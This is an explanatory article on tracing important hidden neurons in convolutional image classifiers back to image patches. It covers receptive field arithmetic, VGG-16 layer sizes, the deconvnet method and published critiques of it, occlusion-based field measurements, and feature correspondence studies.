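# Tracing important hidden neurons in a convolutional network back to image patches

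## Hidden neurons and their receptive fields

A convolutional neural network is an artificial neural network, used mainly on images, that computes its output through a sequence of layers. The first layer takes in the pixels, each later layer takes in the previous layer's output, and the last layer gives one score per class, such as "tabby cat" or "fire engine". The layers in between are the hidden layers, and each number they produce is the output of a hidden neuron. Training sets the network's weights from labelled examples. Nobody specifies what each hidden neuron should detect, so researchers have to find that out after training.

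One way to investigate what a classification rests on is to pick the neurons that seem to matter most to it and show the piece of the image behind each one's value. Suppose a network classifies a photograph as a dog. If the pieces show an ear and a muzzle, that is some evidence that the classification rests on the dog, but if they show the lawn, it may rest on the background. Researchers have published methods for parts of this process since 2013, and APPLE, an algorithm from 2017–2018, covers all of it. All such methods are constrained by the network's geometry, which determines the pixels a given hidden neuron can depend on.

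### One small convolution

A convolutional layer works by sliding a small grid of weights, the filter or kernel, over its input. D2L's *Convolutions for Images*, a chapter of an online textbook, has an example small enough to do by hand:

```
input        kernel      output
0 1 2        0 1         19 25
3 4 5        2 3         37 43
6 7 8
```

A convolution places the kernel over the top-left corner of the input, multiplies each weight by the number beneath it, and adds the products: 0·0 + 1·1 + 2·3 + 3·4 = 19. Moving the kernel one place to the right gives 25, and the two positions in the lower row give 37 and 43. The resulting grid is a feature map.

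A filter's weights determine which pattern it detects. For example, a filter with the weights 1 and −1 side by side detects vertical edges. The weighted sum is 0 where neighbouring pixels are equal, 1 where white (1) turns to black (0), and −1 where black turns to white. In a trained network, the weights are learned from the training data, and the patterns that deeper layers detect are usually hard to describe in words.

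Most layers add a constant, the bias, to every sum and then apply a ReLU (rectified linear unit), which replaces negative numbers with zero and leaves the rest unchanged. With a bias of −30, the four outputs above become −11, −5, 7 and 13, and the ReLU turns them into 0, 0, 7 and 13. A neuron is active when its value after the ReLU is above zero, and strongly active when that value is large compared with its usual values.

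Max pooling, which has no weights to learn, shrinks a feature map by keeping only the largest number in each small window. For example, it keeps 13 from a 2×2 window containing 0, 0, 7 and 13.

Stride is the number of places the kernel or pooling window moves at a time. The example has a stride of 1. With a stride of 2, the kernel would fit into the 3×3 input only once, and the output would be the single number 19. Padding is a border of extra values, normally zeros, around the input. Without padding, any kernel wider than one place shrinks the feature map, as when the 3×3 input above gave a 2×2 output. A 3×3 kernel with a border one place wide gives an output the same size as its input.

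### Units and channels

Real inputs have depth as well as height and width. A colour image consists of three grids, for red, green and blue, and a filter has a separate slice of weights for each. *What are the Receptive, Effective Receptive, and Projective Fields of Neurons* (Le and Borji, 2017) gives the example of a 5×5 filter on a colour image, which has 5 × 5 × 3 = 75 weights plus one bias. The filter adds the results from all three slices, so it produces only one feature map. A layer stacks the feature maps from its many filters, and each filter in the next layer has one slice for every map in the stack.

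A channel is one learned filter of a layer, together with the feature map it produces for an image. A unit is one channel at one grid position, and its value is a single number. In the small example, the channel is the kernel with all four outputs, and 19 is the value of one unit. Papers on the subject use "neuron" for both, often without specifying which, and this causes confusion when someone asks where in the image a neuron's evidence lies.

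A unit's receptive field is the region of the input that can affect it. The term comes from neurophysiology, from Hubel and Wiesel's experiments on the visual cortex around 1960. The receptive field of the unit with the value 19 is the four pixels with the values 0, 1, 3 and 4, and that of the unit with the value 43 is the pixels with the values 4, 5, 7 and 8. A channel has no such region, because its filter passes over every position and the receptive fields of its units together cover the whole image. Fleuret makes the same distinction in the lecture slides *Convolutions*, where a channel is an activation map and a receptive field belongs to one component of the output. A method for tracing a channel back to an image patch must therefore include a way to choose a position.

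All the units at the same grid position in a layer, one per channel, have the same receptive field. Their weights differ, so they can produce different values from the same pixels.

### The width of the field

Two numbers per layer are enough to compute the width of a receptive field. Let *r* be the width of a unit's field in pixels and *j* the distance in pixels between the centres of two neighbouring units' fields. Each input pixel is its own field, so *r* = 1 and *j* = 1 at the input.

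Now add a layer with a kernel *k* places wide and a stride *s*. A unit in the new layer takes in *k* neighbouring units of the old one. The first of those has a field of *r* pixels. Each of the other *k* − 1 has a field of the same width that starts *j* pixels further on, so each adds *j* pixels to the total:

$$r_{new} = r + (k-1)\cdot j$$

Two neighbouring units in the new layer start *s* units apart in the old layer, and each of those steps is worth *j* pixels:

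$$j_{new} = j\cdot s$$

A layer's stride widens the receptive fields of every layer after it, but not its own. This is why pooling early in a network has such a large effect on later layers.

In the small example, the 2×2 kernel gives *r* = 1 + 1·1 = 2. A second 2×2 layer, either convolution or pooling, gives *r* = 2 + 1·1 = 3, which covers the whole input. Three 3×3 convolutions in a row, with stride 1, give *r* = 3, 5 and 7, so the last has the same receptive field size as a single 7×7 layer. A ReLU acts on one number at a time, so it counts as a kernel of width 1 and leaves *r* unchanged.

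Trumpp, Çağatan and colleagues (2026), in *Higher Resolution, Better Generalization*, use the recursion in this form. One can also run it from the other end. Araujo, Norris and Sim (2019), in *Computing Receptive Fields of Convolutional Neural Networks*, start with a single output unit and work back to the pixels, and solve the recurrence into one sum over the layers:

$$r = 1 + \sum_{l=1}^{L} (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i$$

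The forward and backward calculations give the same receptive field size. Le and Borji ran both on an eleven-layer part of a network for estimating human poses and got 400 pixels each time. The forward calculation gives the size for every layer in one pass, while the backward calculation needs a separate pass for each layer.

This arithmetic gives the theoretical receptive field. It uses only kernel sizes and strides and ignores the weights, so the result is an upper bound on the pixels a unit uses. In the small example, the top-left pixel belongs to the first unit's theoretical field, but it meets only one weight, which is 0, so changing the pixel cannot change any output. In trained networks the gap is large: Luo, Li and colleagues (2017) found in *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* that the pixels with real influence fill only a fraction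 of the theoretical field. They call the distribution of this influence the effective receptive field. Le and Borji use the same term for the theoretical field, so a reader can't tell from the term alone which of the two a paper has computed.

### Where the field lies

A patch needs a place as well as a width. Number the pixels along one side of the image from 0, and let *c* be the centre of the field of the first unit in a layer. At the input *c* = 0. With *p* places of padding on the left, the new layer's first kernel position starts at place −*p* of the old layer and ends at −*p* + *k* − 1. Its midpoint is (*k* − 1)/2 − *p*, and each place is worth *j* pixels, so

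$$c_{new} = c + \left(\frac{k-1}{2} - p\right)\cdot j$$

The receptive field of the unit at position *i*, counting from 0, is centred at *c* + *i*·*j*, using the layer's values of *c* and *j*, and extends (*r* − 1)/2 pixels to either side. The same calculation applies separately to rows and columns.

Padding does not change the width of the receptive field, but it shifts the first fields past the edge of the image. For a unit near the border, part of the field covers zeros that a layer added, which contain no image content to show as a patch.

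For this reason, Yang, An and Xu (2022) avoid padding in *Localizing Semantic Patches for Accelerating Image Classification*, and argue that it destroys the exact correspondence between a grid position and an image patch. They built a small network without padding whose last feature map has receptive fields 95 pixels wide, spaced 8 pixels apart. On an image 224 pixels wide, that gives ⌊(224 − 95)/8⌋ + 1 = 17 positions a side, or 289 patches, each full size and wholly inside the image. "Destroys" seems too strong, since the formulas above still give the exact edges of every field in a padded network, though fields that extend into the padding no longer correspond to full-size patches of real pixels.

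### VGG-16 layer by layer

VGG-16 is a convenient network for calculating receptive field sizes because nearly all its layers are alike. Simonyan and Zisserman (2014), in *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition*, tested networks of up to 19 weight layers with 3×3 filters. VGG-16, one of these networks, has 13 convolutional layers in five blocks, followed by three fully connected layers, in which every unit receives every value from the previous layer. Each convolution has a 3×3 kernel, stride 1 and padding 1. Each block ends in a 2×2 max pooling with stride 2. The input is a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels.

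In the table, conv3_2 means the second convolution of the third block. The step, *j*, is the distance between neighbouring fields, and the last column gives the area of a full field as a share of the image's area.

| Layer | Channels | Grid | Step (pixels) | Field (pixels a side) | Share of image area |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv1_1 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 3 | 0.02% |
| conv1_2 | 64 | 224 × 224 | 1 | 5 | 0.05% |
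| pool1 | 64 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 6 | 0.07% |
| conv2_1 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 10 | 0.2% |
| conv2_2 | 128 | 112 × 112 | 2 | 14 | 0.4% |
| pool2 | 128 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 16 | 0.5% |
| conv3_1 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 24 | 1.1% |
| conv3_2 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 32 | 2.0% |
| conv3_3 | 256 | 56 × 56 | 4 | 40 | 3.2% |
| pool3 | 256 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 44 | 3.9% |
| conv4_1 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 60 | 7.2% |
| conv4_2 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 76 | 12% |
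| conv4_3 | 512 | 28 × 28 | 8 | 92 | 17% |
| pool4 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 100 | 20% |
| conv5_1 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 132 | 35% |
| conv5_2 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 164 | 54% |
| conv5_3 | 512 | 14 × 14 | 16 | 196 | 77% |
| pool5 | 512 | 7 × 7 | 32 | 212 | 90% |

The last row matches the totals that Araujo and colleagues computed with their software library, a field of 212 pixels and a step of 32. A 3×3 convolution adds 2 pixels to the field in the first block and 32 in the fifth, because four poolings lie in between. A unit in the first fully connected layer takes input from all 7 × 7 positions of pool5, so its field is 212 + 6·32 = 404 pixels wide and covers the whole image. The theoretical field therefore gives no location for units in the fully connected layers.

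Padding of 1 balances a 3×3 kernel, so the convolutions leave *c* unchanged, and only the poolings shift it, to 0.5, 1.5, 3.5, 7.5 and 15.5. In conv5_3 the centres lie at 7.5, 23.5, 39.5 and so on to 215.5. These are the midpoints of the tiles in a 14 × 14 grid of 16-pixel squares covering the image, so stretching the feature map to the size of the image puts each unit's value in the right place. Yang and colleagues object to the habit of treating a unit in conv5_3 as standing for its 16-pixel tile. The unit's theoretical field has 150 times the area of the tile.

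Receptive fields near the border extend past the image. The field of the corner unit in conv5_3 runs from pixel −90 to pixel 105 both horizontally and vertically. Only 106 of its 196 columns, and as many of its rows, lie on the image, so about 29% of its area covers the image and the rest is padding. Only the middle four of the layer's 196 grid positions have fields that fit entirely inside the image, and in pool5 only one does. The patch for a deep unit is therefore almost always cropped, and its size depends on the unit's position.

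Most later networks have even wider receptive fields. Araujo and colleagues list widths of 483 pixels for ResNet-50, 1,027 for ResNet-101 and 3,039 for Inception-ResNet-v2. In these networks, several paths lead from the pixels to a unit, and if the paths are aligned, the one with the widest field determines the unit's field. The researchers also found that classification accuracy rises roughly with the logarithm of the field size, and they conjecture that a large field is necessary but not sufficient for good recognition. The networks they compared differ in many other ways, so this is weak evidence for the conjecture. If they are right, though, building networks with small fields to get small patches from deep layers would reduce accuracy.

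The field is a fixed number of pixels whatever the size of the image, so it covers a larger share of a small image. Trumpp and colleagues examined a network that is common in reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards how to act, in their case in video games. The network's last convolution has a field 141 pixels wide, while the usual input is 64 pixels wide. Even at 112 pixels, the largest image size in their main experiments, the field was wider than the image, which they call surprising.

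### Which pixels to show

To trace a strongly active hidden neuron back to the image, a researcher must decide which pixels to show as its patch, and then check whether that patch lies on the object that the network is supposed to have recognised. The theoretical receptive field is a poor choice of patch for a unit in conv5_3. All 512 units at the same grid position would get the same cropped picture, whatever their filters detect, and the picture for a horizontally adjacent unit would share 180 of its 196 columns. The crop would also cover so much of the photograph that it would usually contain some of the main object, whether or not the unit responded to it. In conv1_1, the first layer, the field is only nine pixels, which is too few to recognise anything in.

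Tracing important hidden neurons back to image patches takes two steps. The first is to rank the neurons by their influence on the classification, because there are too many to inspect individually. VGG-16 has 4,224 channels in its convolutional layers and, for a single image, about 13.5 million units. The second step is to trace each chosen neuron back to the pixels that its value depends on. Either step can fail on its own. If a neuron had no influence on the classification, its patch is no evidence about the classification, even when traced perfectly. A correct ranking is also of little use if the patch shows pixels that the neuron did not depend on.

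## Projecting activations back to pixels with a deconvnet, 2013–2018

Zeiler and Fergus (2013), in *Visualizing and Understanding Convolutional Networks*, described a way to trace a chosen hidden neuron back to pixels with a deconvolutional network, or deconvnet, which runs a trained network's operations in reverse. It starts from one activation and produces a picture the size of the input image, whose non-zero pixels are the ones it traces the activation to. Zeiler and colleagues had earlier used deconvnets to learn features from unlabelled images, but this deconvnet is not trained and takes all its weights from the network under study. APPLE uses a deconvnet to find its patches.

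### The procedure

1. Run the image forward through the network. At every max pooling, record which place in each window held the largest value. Zeiler and Fergus call these records switches.
2. Choose one unit and set all other activations in its layer to zero.
3. Unpool: put each value back in the place that the switch recorded, and fill the rest of the window with zeros.
4. Rectify: apply a ReLU to the result, so that negative values become zero.
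5. Filter: send each value back to the places that the layer's filter took in, multiplied by the filter's own weights.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 for each layer below, leaving out step 3 where there is no pooling, until the signal reaches the pixels.

The deconvnet needs the switches because max pooling discards positions. When pooling reduces a window of 0, 0, 7 and 13 to 13, it discards which corner the 13 came from. The deconvnet rectifies because the forward feature maps contain no negative numbers, and Zeiler and Fergus wanted the reconstructed maps to have none either. The filtering step only approximately undoes a convolution.

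A one-dimensional example shows one round of steps 3 to 5. A feature map holds the values 1, 3, 2 and 0, and the network pools them in pairs. On the way back, a signal of 5 arrives in the first pooled cell.

```
position                   1    2    3    4
feature map                1    3    2    0
pooled in pairs               3         2       (from positions 2 and 3)

signal coming back            5         0
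unpool                     0    5    0    0
rectify                    0    5    0    0
filter with (1, 2, 1)      5   10    5    0
```

The signal is 5 although the pooled value was 3, because the weights of the layers above multiplied it on the way down. The switch returns it to position 2. On the way up, the filter computed the value at position 2 as 1 × pixel 1 + 2 × pixel 2 + 1 × pixel 3, so on the way back those three pixels receive 1 × 5, 2 × 5 and 1 × 5. A program can do this by flipping each filter vertically and horizontally and sliding it over the map as usual. Flipping doesn't change a symmetric filter such as (1, 2, 1). The rectifying step would have set a signal of −5 to 0, and nothing would have reached the pixels.

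The patch is the part of the original image inside the smallest rectangle that contains all the non-zero pixels. In the example, the rectangle covers positions 1 to 3.

This rectangle can't extend beyond the unit's theoretical receptive field, because each reverse step stays within the region that the forward step used. Unpooling puts a value inside the original pooling window, the transposed filter sends it only to positions that the forward filter covered, and rectification can only change values to zero. The rectangle can be smaller than the field because unpooling fills only one position in each window. In the example, the first pooled cell has a theoretical field of four positions, from 0 (padding) to 3, and the non-zero values cover three of them.

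### What Zeiler and Fergus saw

Zeiler and Fergus applied the procedure to an eight-layer network they had trained on 1.3 million labelled photographs in 1,000 classes from ImageNet. For a random selection of channels in each layer, they found the nine strongest activations across the validation images and projected each one separately. They printed the projections beside the matching crops of the photographs.

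Layer 2 responded to corners and to combinations of edges and colours, and layer 3 to textures, such as mesh patterns and text. Layer 4 was more specific to particular classes, with channels for dog faces and birds' legs, and layer 5 responded to entire objects in varying poses, such as keyboards and dogs. For one layer 5 channel, the nine crops seemed to have little in common, but the projections highlighted the grass in the background of each.

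The projections also helped them improve AlexNet, the 2012 network by Krizhevsky and colleagues. They noticed artefacts in layer 2 and traced them to the large stride of the first layer. They reduced the first layer's filters from 11×11 to 7×7 and its stride from 4 to 2. The share of validation images whose correct class was not among the five highest-scoring classes fell from 18.1% in their copy of AlexNet to 16.5%.

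To check that the projections showed the right part of the image, Zeiler and Fergus slid a grey square over three test images. For each position of the square, they recorded the total activity of the strongest channel in layer 5 and the probability of the correct class. In a photograph of a Pomeranian, the strongest channel projected to the dog's face, and its activity dropped when the square covered the face. They concluded that the projections are "accurate representations of the input pattern that stimulates the given feature map". The check supports the location of the projections, but it used three images and measured a whole channel, while a projection starts from one unit.

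The same three images show why tracing a strongly active neuron is not enough to explain a classification. In a photograph of a car wheel, the strongest channel responded to text on the car, but the probability of the correct class depended most on the wheel. In a photograph of an Afghan hound, the strongest channel responded to faces, but the classification depended on the dog.

### How the deconvnet differs from the gradient

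The gradient of a unit's value measures how much the value would change if each pixel changed slightly. Backpropagation computes it by working backwards through the layers. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (2013) shows that the deconvnet's unpooling and filtering are the same operations as in backpropagation, and that the two methods differ only at the ReLU. Backpropagation lets the signal through where the ReLU's input was positive during the forward pass, whereas the deconvnet lets it through where the signal itself is positive, regardless of that input.

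Guided backpropagation, which Springenberg and colleagues introduced in 2014, applies both conditions. It is closely related to the deconvnet, but several of the best-known tests cover only guided backpropagation. The table shows what each rule does to a signal of 5 or −5.

| ReLU input on the way up | Signal on the way back | Gradient | Deconvnet | Guided backpropagation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
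| 3 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| −1 | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 3 | −5 | −5 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Zeiler and Fergus also tried the backpropagation rule and found that it produced much less clear pictures. Clarity is a questionable reason to prefer a rule if the pictures are meant as evidence about the network. Unlike the gradient, the deconvnet's output has no exact meaning. Because of its rule, the deconvnet also takes nothing from the image except the starting activation and the switches.

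### Swapping the neuron

Mahendran and Vedaldi (2016), in *Salient deconvolutional networks*, investigated how much of a projection comes from the chosen neuron and how much from the information recorded on the forward pass. Zeiler and Fergus had searched a large collection for the images that most excite a channel, then used the switches recorded from those images. Their projections may therefore look right for the neuron simply because the images were chosen to excite it.

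In the worked example, suppose a different neuron in a higher layer sends a signal of 8 to the first pooled cell. The switch still points to position 2, so the pixels receive 8, 16 and 8. Once the brightness is adjusted for display, this is the same picture as 5, 10 and 5. In a real layer, two neurons also weight the channels below them differently, so their pictures could differ. Mahendran and Vedaldi tested whether they do.

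Mahendran and Vedaldi ran a photograph of a house through AlexNet and kept the information recorded in that forward pass fixed. They then ran the reverse pass from the most active neuron, from a random neuron that still gave a non-zero picture, and from a random positive mixture of all neurons. They tested the last pooling layer and the layer of class scores, using the deconvnet, the gradient and a hybrid with the same ReLU rule as guided backpropagation. Changing the starting point barely changed the picture, especially in the layer of class scores. They concluded that reversed networks are poor at characterising individual neurons, particularly deep ones.

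They judged this similarity by eye, but they also measured how much of an image the recorded information contains. They trained separate networks to reconstruct images from a network's output, with some of the recorded information as extra input. The reconstruction error was 36% lower with the switches than with the ReLU masks, which record which ReLU inputs were positive. It was 15% lower with both than with the switches alone. The switches therefore contain a good deal of information about the image, regardless of which neuron is chosen.

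Another of their experiments tested whether the deconvnet can find the main object in a photograph. On 4,276 ImageNet images with hand-marked objects, they projected the highest class score back to pixels and gave the result to GrabCut, a standard program for separating an object from its background. They then measured overlap with the marked object, dividing the shared area by the combined area. With AlexNet, the deconvnet scored 48.3% and the gradient 57.1%. A fixed blurry spot in the middle of every image scored 46.3%, and it beat the deconvnet on the share of correctly labelled pixels, 79.0% to 75.9%. The deconvnet did poorly here, but the theoretical receptive field of a class score is the whole image, so the test doesn't show how the method performs for a unit in a middle layer.

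The grass channel is hard to reconcile with the claim that the neuron hardly matters. If the switches determined nearly everything, its projections should have shown the foreground objects in the crops as well as the grass. Mahendran and Vedaldi's deconvnet pictures were also less sharp than those Zeiler and Fergus published. Mahendran and Vedaldi suspected that the modified AlexNet was responsible, but could not get a copy to check. The layer-by-layer account depends less on what determines the projections, because the nine images for each channel come from its activations, not from the deconvnet. If all nine show dogs, that is evidence about the channel even without a projection.

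### Recovering the image from random filters

Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) argue in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that the deconvnet and guided backpropagation produce such clear pictures because they mostly reconstruct the input image. They argue that this reconstruction has little to do with the network's decision.

Their proof starts with an untrained network that has one convolutional layer with random weights, a ReLU and a fully connected layer that gives the class scores. Guided backpropagation from a class score adds up, for each small piece *y* of the image, the filters that gave a positive response to it. To see what such a sum looks like, take the two-pixel piece (2, 1) and eight filters that point in eight evenly spaced directions: (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1), (−1, 1) and so on. Four of them give a positive response: (1,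 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and (1, −1). Their sum is (3, 1), which is already brighter on the left, like the piece itself. With many random filters *w*, whose weights come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation *c*, the average contribution points exactly in the direction of the piece:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[w\cdot \mathbf{1}(w^{T}y>0)\big] = \frac{c}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\cdot\frac{y}{\lVert y\rVert}$$

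Here **1** equals 1 if the condition in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. Adding up all the pieces gives something close to the image, whichever class score one starts from. With a realistic number of filters, this works only if the filters are small, as they are in convolutional networks.

The deconvnet ignores whether a filter's response was positive, so in this network it adds up filters of all directions. The eight filters in the example sum to (0, 0), and for random filters the result is noise. With max pooling, the deconvnet recovers the image too. The largest value in a pooling window is usually positive, so a switch usually marks a place where the filter responded positively. This restores the condition that the deconvnet's ReLU rule leaves out. The recovery is imperfect because the largest value in a window can be zero, and pooling discards a positive value if the window contains a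 larger one. Nie and colleagues suggest that this causes the texture-like artefacts in deconvnet pictures.

Their experiments agree with the theory. In a random network with 256 filters, the deconvnet turned a photograph of a tabby cat into noise, but the cat became recognisable after they added max pooling. In VGG-16 with random weights, the deconvnet reproduced the fine detail of the photograph. Because a network with random weights has learned nothing about cats, a clear deconvnet image of a cat is not evidence that a network has recognised one.

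In a trained network, the recovery is only partial. For example, early filters often detect edges, so parts of the image without edges tend to drop out. The theory is also less rigorous for trained networks because it relies on the observation that the neurons in VGG-16's first fully connected layer have similarly distributed weights. The experiments, however, test trained networks directly. For each of 10,000 ImageNet images, Nie and colleagues projected two randomly chosen class scores back to pixels and measured the distance between the two pictures. The average distance was much smaller for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation than for the gradient. They also altered a photograph of a panda very slightly so that VGG-16 classified it as a busby, a kind of fur hat. The gradient picture changed a lot, while the deconvnet and guided backpropagation pictures stayed almost the same.

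Nie and colleagues also replaced the trained weights of some layers with random ones, but only for guided backpropagation. When the convolutional layers kept their trained weights, randomizing the fully connected layers made almost no difference.

### Randomising the weights

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues turned this kind of experiment into a general test. A saliency map marks the pixels relevant to a network's output. If the map stays the same when random numbers replace the learned weights, it can't explain anything the network has learned.

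Adebayo and colleagues randomised Inception v3, an ImageNet classifier, in 17 stages, from the class scores down towards the pixels. After each stage they compared the new map with the original. The gradient map changed, but the guided backpropagation map did not, however much of the network they had randomised. In another test, they shuffled the training labels and trained networks until the networks had memorised more than 95% of the wrong labels. For a handwritten zero, guided backpropagation still marked most of the digit as positive evidence. They also found that a simple edge detector, which uses no network, gives strikingly similar pictures.

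Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, tested the deconvnet and seven other methods, including several forms of relevance propagation. They randomised the weights of VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network from the last layer to the first, and compared the maps for 200 images. Only one method gave maps that depended on the weights of the later layers; the deconvnet and the other six did not. Sixt and colleagues prove why some of these methods fail, but for the deconvnet and guided backpropagation they rely on the analysis by Nie and colleagues.

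These tests all project a class score, so they have limited relevance to hidden neurons. A projection from a unit in conv4_3 of VGG-16 never passes through the fully connected layers, so randomising them should not change it. A relevant test would check whether the unit's picture depends on the weights between it and the pixels, particularly its own filter. Mahendran and Vedaldi's neuron swap in the last pooling layer comes closest to this, because neurons at the same position differ only in their filters and switches. The swap hardly changed the pictures.

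Other researchers have criticised the randomisation test. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) shows that its results depend on the data. In one experiment, each image contained a digit and a shape, and one network learned to name the digit while another learned to name the shape. Guided backpropagation highlighted the object each network had learned to name, and its maps for a random network looked different. It therefore passed this version of the test, as did the gradient. This is good evidence against the claim that guided backpropagation ignores the trained network altogether. It doesn't resolve the problem raised by the neuron swap, because the two networks differ in all their weights and not just in the neuron chosen.

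Researchers still used the test in 2026, mostly with newer methods. *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026) applies it to VGG-16 as an additional check, but acknowledges published objections to randomising from the top down. *Playing the Network Backward* (2026) finds that the backward calculation can take different paths through trained and randomised networks even when the maps look alike. Similar maps are therefore weaker evidence of an identical calculation than they seem, though someone who sees only the map still can't tell the networks apart. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026), a review, still calls the randomisation result one of the strongest empirical criticisms of guided backpropagation. For the deconvnet itself, the most direct evidence still seems to come from work done between 2016 and 2019.

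### The outline of the patch

Image recovery and the randomisation results concern the picture that the deconvnet produces inside the rectangle. They matter less to someone who uses the deconvnet only to place the rectangle and then crops the patch from the original photograph. That person mainly needs to know whether the rectangle shows which region the neuron used.

Mahendran and Vedaldi also found that the extent of a projection depends on the network's architecture, not on its weights or the image. A projection from VGG-16's last pooling layer seems to cover a limited area, but faint, nonzero pixels extend well beyond it. These became visible when Mahendran and Vedaldi raised the pixel values to the power 0.1, which brightens a pixel from a millionth of the maximum to a quarter of it. They used their hybrid method to show this, but the deconvnet probably behaves the same way, because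 its ReLU rule does not block signals where the forward input was negative.

A rectangle around all the non-zero pixels in a deconvnet projection is likely to fill most of the unit's theoretical receptive field. In VGG-16, a unit in the last pooling layer has a receptive field 212 pixels wide. Unpooling returns the unit's value to a single position in conv5_3, which limits the rectangle to a width of 196 pixels. The earlier pooling layers probably narrow it very little, because each has 64 to 512 channels with different switches, and some of those switches will point to the outer edge of their windows.

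Ignoring pixels below a certain brightness would give a smaller rectangle, but its size would depend on the chosen threshold. Different neurons at the same position would also still get similar rectangles, because the fading towards the edges comes mainly from the architecture. This is a modest problem in the middle layers. A rectangle for a unit in conv3_3 is at most 40 pixels wide, so it gives a fairly precise location even if it fills the whole receptive field. For a unit in conv5_3, the rectangle may show little more than the unit's position in the grid.

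## Measuring the region a neuron uses, 2014–2016

A deconvnet works backwards from a neuron to the pixels. One can also work forwards by covering part of the image and recording whether the neuron's value changes. Zeiler and Fergus did this with a grey square on three photographs to check their projections. *Object Detectors Emerge in Deep Scene CNNs* (Zhou, Khosla and colleagues, 2014) used this method to measure receptive fields and compared the results with the theoretical sizes.

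### Covering parts of the image

Zhou and colleagues measured two networks with AlexNet's architecture. ImageNet-CNN had learned to name the objects in ImageNet's photographs. Places-CNN had learned to name scenes, such as bedrooms and art galleries, from 2.4 million photographs in 205 categories. The researchers use "unit" for a whole channel, and they measured one field per channel as follows:

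1. Run about 200,000 photographs through the network, roughly half of scenes and half of objects, and keep the *K* photographs that activate the channel most strongly.
2. Make about 5,000 copies of each photograph, and cover a different place in each copy with an 11×11 square of random pixels. The places lie 3 pixels apart. On an image 227 pixels wide, this gives 73 places a side, or 5,329 in all.
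3. Run the copies through the network and record how much the activation changes for each place. This gives a discrepancy map of the photograph.
4. Shift each map so that the position of the channel's strongest activation lies in the middle, then average the *K* maps.

Without the shift, the average would mix regions from all over the photographs.

The table gives the theoretical and measured widths in pixels, and the measured width as a share of the theoretical width. The figures after ± presumably show the spread between channels.

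| Layer | Theoretical | Places-CNN | Share | ImageNet-CNN | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| pool1 | 19 | 17.8 ± 1.6 | 94% | 17.9 ± 1.6 | 94% |
| pool2 | 67 | 37.4 ± 5.9 | 56% | 36.7 ± 5.4 | 55% |
| conv3 | 99 | 52.1 ± 10.6 | 53% | 51.1 ± 9.9 | 52% |
| conv4 | 131 | 60.0 ± 13.7 | 46% | 60.4 ± 16.0 | 46% |
| pool5 | 195 | 72.0 ± 20.0 | 37% | 70.3 ± 21.6 | 36% |

The gap widens with depth. In pool5, the theoretical field would cover 74% of a 227-pixel image, while a square 72 pixels wide covers 10%. Channels in the same layer also differ a lot, although their theoretical fields are identical. But the two networks have nearly the same average sizes in every layer, even though one learned objects and the other scenes. This suggests the average size depends more on the architecture than on the task.

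The absolute sizes are less certain than the trend. Zhou and colleagues describe the procedure without giving a cutoff for where the averaged region ends. The occluder also blurs the maps, because it can touch the edge of a field while its centre lies outside. This hardly matters for a field of 195 pixels, but in pool1 the occluder is more than half as wide as the field, so we can't conclude much from the 94%.

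Zhou and colleagues then used the measured fields to cut out regions from each channel's top 60 images. They asked workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to name the common theme and mark the images that did not fit. In about 60% of the channels in each layer, more than 75% of the images fitted the theme. Channels in pool1 and pool2 more often responded to simple elements and colours, and those in conv4 and pool5 to objects and scenes. The test covered only each channel's strongest activations, so the theme may not hold for weaker ones.

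In *Deep Neural Networks predict Hierarchical Spatio-temporal Cortical Dynamics*, Cichy, Khosla and colleagues (2016) also mapped the image area that mainly drives each neuron in an eight-layer network. They again found that these areas were larger in deeper layers.

### Matching features across photographs

A unit with a wide receptive field could be useless for locating anything if it responded the same way wherever in the field an object lay. In *Do Convnets Learn Correspondence?*, Long, Zhang and Darrell (2014) tested whether this happens, using a network almost identical to AlexNet. Its receptive fields were 99, 131 and 163 pixels wide in conv3, conv4 and conv5, and neighbouring fields were 16 pixels apart.

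They combined the values of all channels at each grid position into one list, the feature vector, and paired it with the 16×16 tile of pixels at the centre of the field. They collected at least a million pairs per layer from PASCAL VOC 2011, a set of labelled photographs. They then rebuilt a new photograph by replacing each tile with the collected tile whose feature vector was most similar, or with the average of the five tiles whose vectors were most similar.

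If the vectors recorded what was in the field but not where, the replacement tiles could come from anywhere in it. Long and colleagues simulated this by choosing tiles at random from neighbourhoods the size of a conv3 field. The real matches gave much more specific pictures, with a bicycle's tyres and a cat's eyes and nose in the right places. In deeper layers, the replacements looked less like the originals but still showed the right kind of thing, such as an eye of another colour or the fur of another animal.

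They also took a random feature vector, found its nearest neighbours and averaged their whole receptive fields. The fields had similar colours in their centres, as one would expect if the pixels near the centre have the most influence.

Several other experiments measured the precision. The researchers aligned photographs of the same kind of object and used the alignment to predict the positions of marked points such as eyes. They compared conv4 features with SIFT, a hand-designed description of small image regions. A prediction counted as correct if its error was less than a set fraction of the object's longer side.

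| Method | Within 10% | Within 5% | Within 2.5% |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| conv4 features | 24.9% | 11.8% | 4.08% |
| SIFT | 24.7% | 10.9% | 3.55% |
| Copying positions without alignment | 19.9% | 7.8% | 2.35% |

Classifiers that named a marked point from the features at its location reached 56% accuracy with conv4 features and 51% with the best version of SIFT. Long and colleagues also moved the classifiers for a cat's left eye and nose one pixel at a time around the true positions. In many cases, the response peaked closer to the true position than the 16-pixel spacing between features would suggest.

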